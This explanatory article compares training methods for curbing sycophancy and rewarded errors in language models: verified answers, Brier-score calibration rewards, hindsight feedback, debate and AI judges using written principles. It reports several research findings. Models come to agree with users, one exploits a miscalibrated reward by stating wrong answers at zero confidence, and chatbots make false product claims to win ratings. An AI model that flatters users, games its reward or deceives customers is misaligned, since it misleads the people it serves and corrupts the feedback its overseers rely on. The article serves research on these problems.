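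Suppose a model says "Harrisburg" 40% of the time and "Philadelphia" 60% of the time, the same split as its raters. Training on the raters' votes at β = 4 would cut "Harrisburg" to 12%. If a program instead gives 1 point for "Harrisburg" and nothing for "Philadelphia", training at the same β raises "Harrisburg" to 97%. The raters' mistake then affects the result only through the model's starting point. But someone has to write the answer key, and if it contained the popular mistake, training would raise "Philadelphia" to 99%.

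A correct checker also removes the reward for sycophancy on the questions it covers. If the question asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, the model is rewarded for answering "Harrisburg", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the user's suggestion. To use this, a developer has to include such suggestions in the training problems, because a model trained only on bare arithmetic is never rewarded for contradicting anyone.

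The benefits therefore may not carry over to conversation. In the checkpoint study by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, in this final stage of training. Tülu 3, which went through a similar stage, barely changed on any of the study's three tests.

The result shows that a final stage of reinforcement learning on verified answers won't necessarily undo a habit of agreement learned earlier. It doesn't show that checking answers makes models sycophantic. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training of a sister model, whose data covered instruction following and general conversation as well as maths and code. If the 7B model's last stage used a similar mixture, the reward for agreeing may have come from something other than checking answers.

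### Rewarding honest confidence

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both receive no reward, so a model loses nothing by stating a guess as a fact. This also matters for content bias, because people miss more errors in confident answers.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state how likely its answer was to be right, and rewarded both the answer and the estimate. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

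reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For a model that is 70% sure the capital is Harrisburg and 30% sure it's Philadelphia, the options compare as follows:

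| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | 70% | 0.49 |
| Harrisburg | 50% | 0.45 |
| Harrisburg | 100% | 0.40 |
| Philadelphia | 30% | 0.09 |
| Philadelphia | 70% | −0.07 |

Using the Brier score alone as the reward would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The honest "Harrisburg, 70%" would score −0.21 on average, while "Pittsburgh, 0%" would score a perfect zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen on practical datasets.

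They also work out which rewards prevent it. If a right answer earns one point, the Brier penalty is safe only if its weight is at most 1. At a weight of 3, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right scores −0.25 on average if it gives that answer and reports 50% confidence. It would score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty fails at any weight because it has no upper limit.

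Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between how confident the model said it was and how often it was right. Training for correctness alone gave an error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced it to 0.03, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

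On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large. The model could also give high confidence to two contradictory answers. The method lengthened answers from 92 to about 249 tokens because the model reasoned about its uncertainty. Leaving out that reasoning cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the error to only 0.09.

The method still needs a true outcome to score against. If a developer used raters' approval as the outcome and 60% of raters favoured "Philadelphia", the model's expected score would be 0.36 for "Philadelphia, 60%" and 0.16 for "Harrisburg, 40%". The model would learn to predict the majority's answer accurately and repeat the majority's mistake.

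### Judging after the consequences

Much of the advice people want can't be checked against an answer key, but it can be judged by its consequences. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may be happy with the chatbot until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked for feedback after the outcome was known. They simulated the outcome because waiting for real purchases would be slow and exposing people to bad advice raises ethical problems.

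In the shopping task, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. A language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the customer's requirement, and only then compared the chatbot's service with an alternative. The simulated outcome depended on the product, not on what the chatbot had said about it. Exaggerating could still lead to a purchase, but it could no longer improve the rating by raising the customer's expectations too high.

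The researchers then had 200 people use one of two trained models. They measured how well the customer did with a score called true utility. The score was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
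|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The models scored almost the same on immediate satisfaction, but customers who used the one trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

In cultural evolution terms, this is still payoff bias, but the payoff is closer to what the customer wanted. It works well here because the outcome is quick and unambiguous. In the study with people, however, participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not have received lower ratings for it later.

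The effect on sycophancy was much smaller, so training the model not to oversell televisions apparently did little to stop it from agreeing with people's opinions. On a test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

Hindsight feedback also depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Liang and colleagues point out that simulation errors give the chatbot no reason to deceive, since they don't depend on what it says. But these errors can still lead to a false answer being rewarded. If the simulation also treats Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital, the simulated traveller will arrive there, find the state government and leave a good rating. Feedback based on real consequences would correct this mistake, but only if the user discovered it.

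### Letting a judge hear both sides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. Each model can help the judge by pointing out errors in the other's answer. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. A rater who would have accepted "Philadelphia" as the capital of Pennsylvania might change their mind after the opposing model quotes a page about the state legislature in Harrisburg.

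The first experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked readers questions about a long passage they hadn't fully read, and gave them written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each. The arguments didn't make the readers' answers more accurate, and neither did letting each side respond to the other in a follow-up.

Later experiments with longer exchanges had better results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. Debate also raised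 the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made human judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training on a judge's verdict would reward persuasiveness.

These gains depend on the setting. The debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, and could quote from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat a single adviser, but where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. A judge who already has all the evidence may gain little from hearing two models argue about it.

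None of these experiments shows what happens after prolonged training to win debates. The reward also still reflects beliefs the judges share. If most judges distrust the source that names Harrisburg, the debater who defends Philadelphia will still win. Debate also takes more work than an ordinary comparison, because a judge has to read a whole exchange for each label.

### Written principles and AI judges

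In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. A model also compares answers against the same principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings. Those comparisons no longer involve human raters who might favour answers that agree with them.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes the strongest case for principles that prohibit specific faults. A rater asked which answer is better has to weigh accuracy, tone, usefulness and much else at once, and can easily reward agreement with the user too. Whether an answer contains a factual error is a narrower question, and its answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Cheng argues that each added prohibition rules out more bad answers without readmitting any that earlier ones excluded.

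This argument is not based on new experiments, and it doesn't account for the judge's own knowledge. A judge who believes Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will apply "don't state falsehoods" by rejecting the correct answer, "Harrisburg". Prohibitions can also conflict in the conversations where sycophancy is a problem, such as when one rule forbids false reassurance and another forbids needless discouragement. Cheng also credits Constitutional AI with making Claude less sycophantic than other models, but companies' finished models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

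Evidence on whether AI judges favour agreement is mixed. In a smaller test by Papadatos and Freedman, feedback on poems became less sycophantic when answers were selected with a reward model trained only on AI preferences, but more sycophantic when they were selected with one trained on both human and AI preferences. The AI-only reward model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for the other, so it may just have been less able to learn to favour agreement. A language model also became slightly more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with the AI-only reward model.

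In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of human raters to supply the training feedback in both conditions. When the model saw only the conversation, it still rewarded the chatbot for false claims about products. The researchers had asked it to act like a customer, so it may have been imitating human taste. But it gave much better feedback once it saw the outcome, so the information it had mattered more here than whether the judge was human.

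Asking an AI judge to rate honesty doesn't guarantee an honest model either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated the answers used to train OLMo 2 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Yet at every stage of training, OLMo 2 became more likely to give way when a user objected. The ratings may not have caused this, since training on comparisons that mostly penalised endorsing false claims also made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

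An AI judge also replaces the judgments of many people with those of one model. If 60% of human raters choose the wrong answer, "Philadelphia", the other 40% keep the reward gap small, and training at β = 4 from an even start produces the wrong answer 84% of the time. A single model that makes this mistake might choose "Philadelphia" in 95% of comparisons, and the same training would then produce it more than 99.9% of the time. Running the judge a thousand times wouldn't help, because its errors aren't independent.

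### How the designs compare

| Design | What it rewards | Bias it weakens | What it leaves | Without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Approval, minus points for endorsing the user's claim | Sycophancy | Raters' shared mistakes and taste for confident wording | Partly: it can detect agreement, but not whether the user is right |
| Verified answers | Passing a check | Amplified majority mistakes, and sycophancy on the questions checked | Guessing, and habits in ordinary conversation | No |
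| Calibration reward | Being right and stating honest confidence | The advantage of confident wording | Errors in the key, and sycophancy about opinions | No, though some of the improvement carries over to new questions |
| Delayed judgement | Approval once the outcome is known | Preference for pleasing but false advice | Mistakes that the outcome or the simulator doesn't reveal | Yes, if somebody can observe or simulate the outcome |
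| Debate | Winning a judge's verdict | Preference for persuasive errors that nobody challenges | Judges' shared beliefs | Yes, mainly where debaters can quote evidence the judge lacks |
| Written principles with an AI judge | Following the rules, as a model interprets them | Human raters' liking for agreement | The judge model's own beliefs and tastes | Yes, within the limits of what the judge knows |
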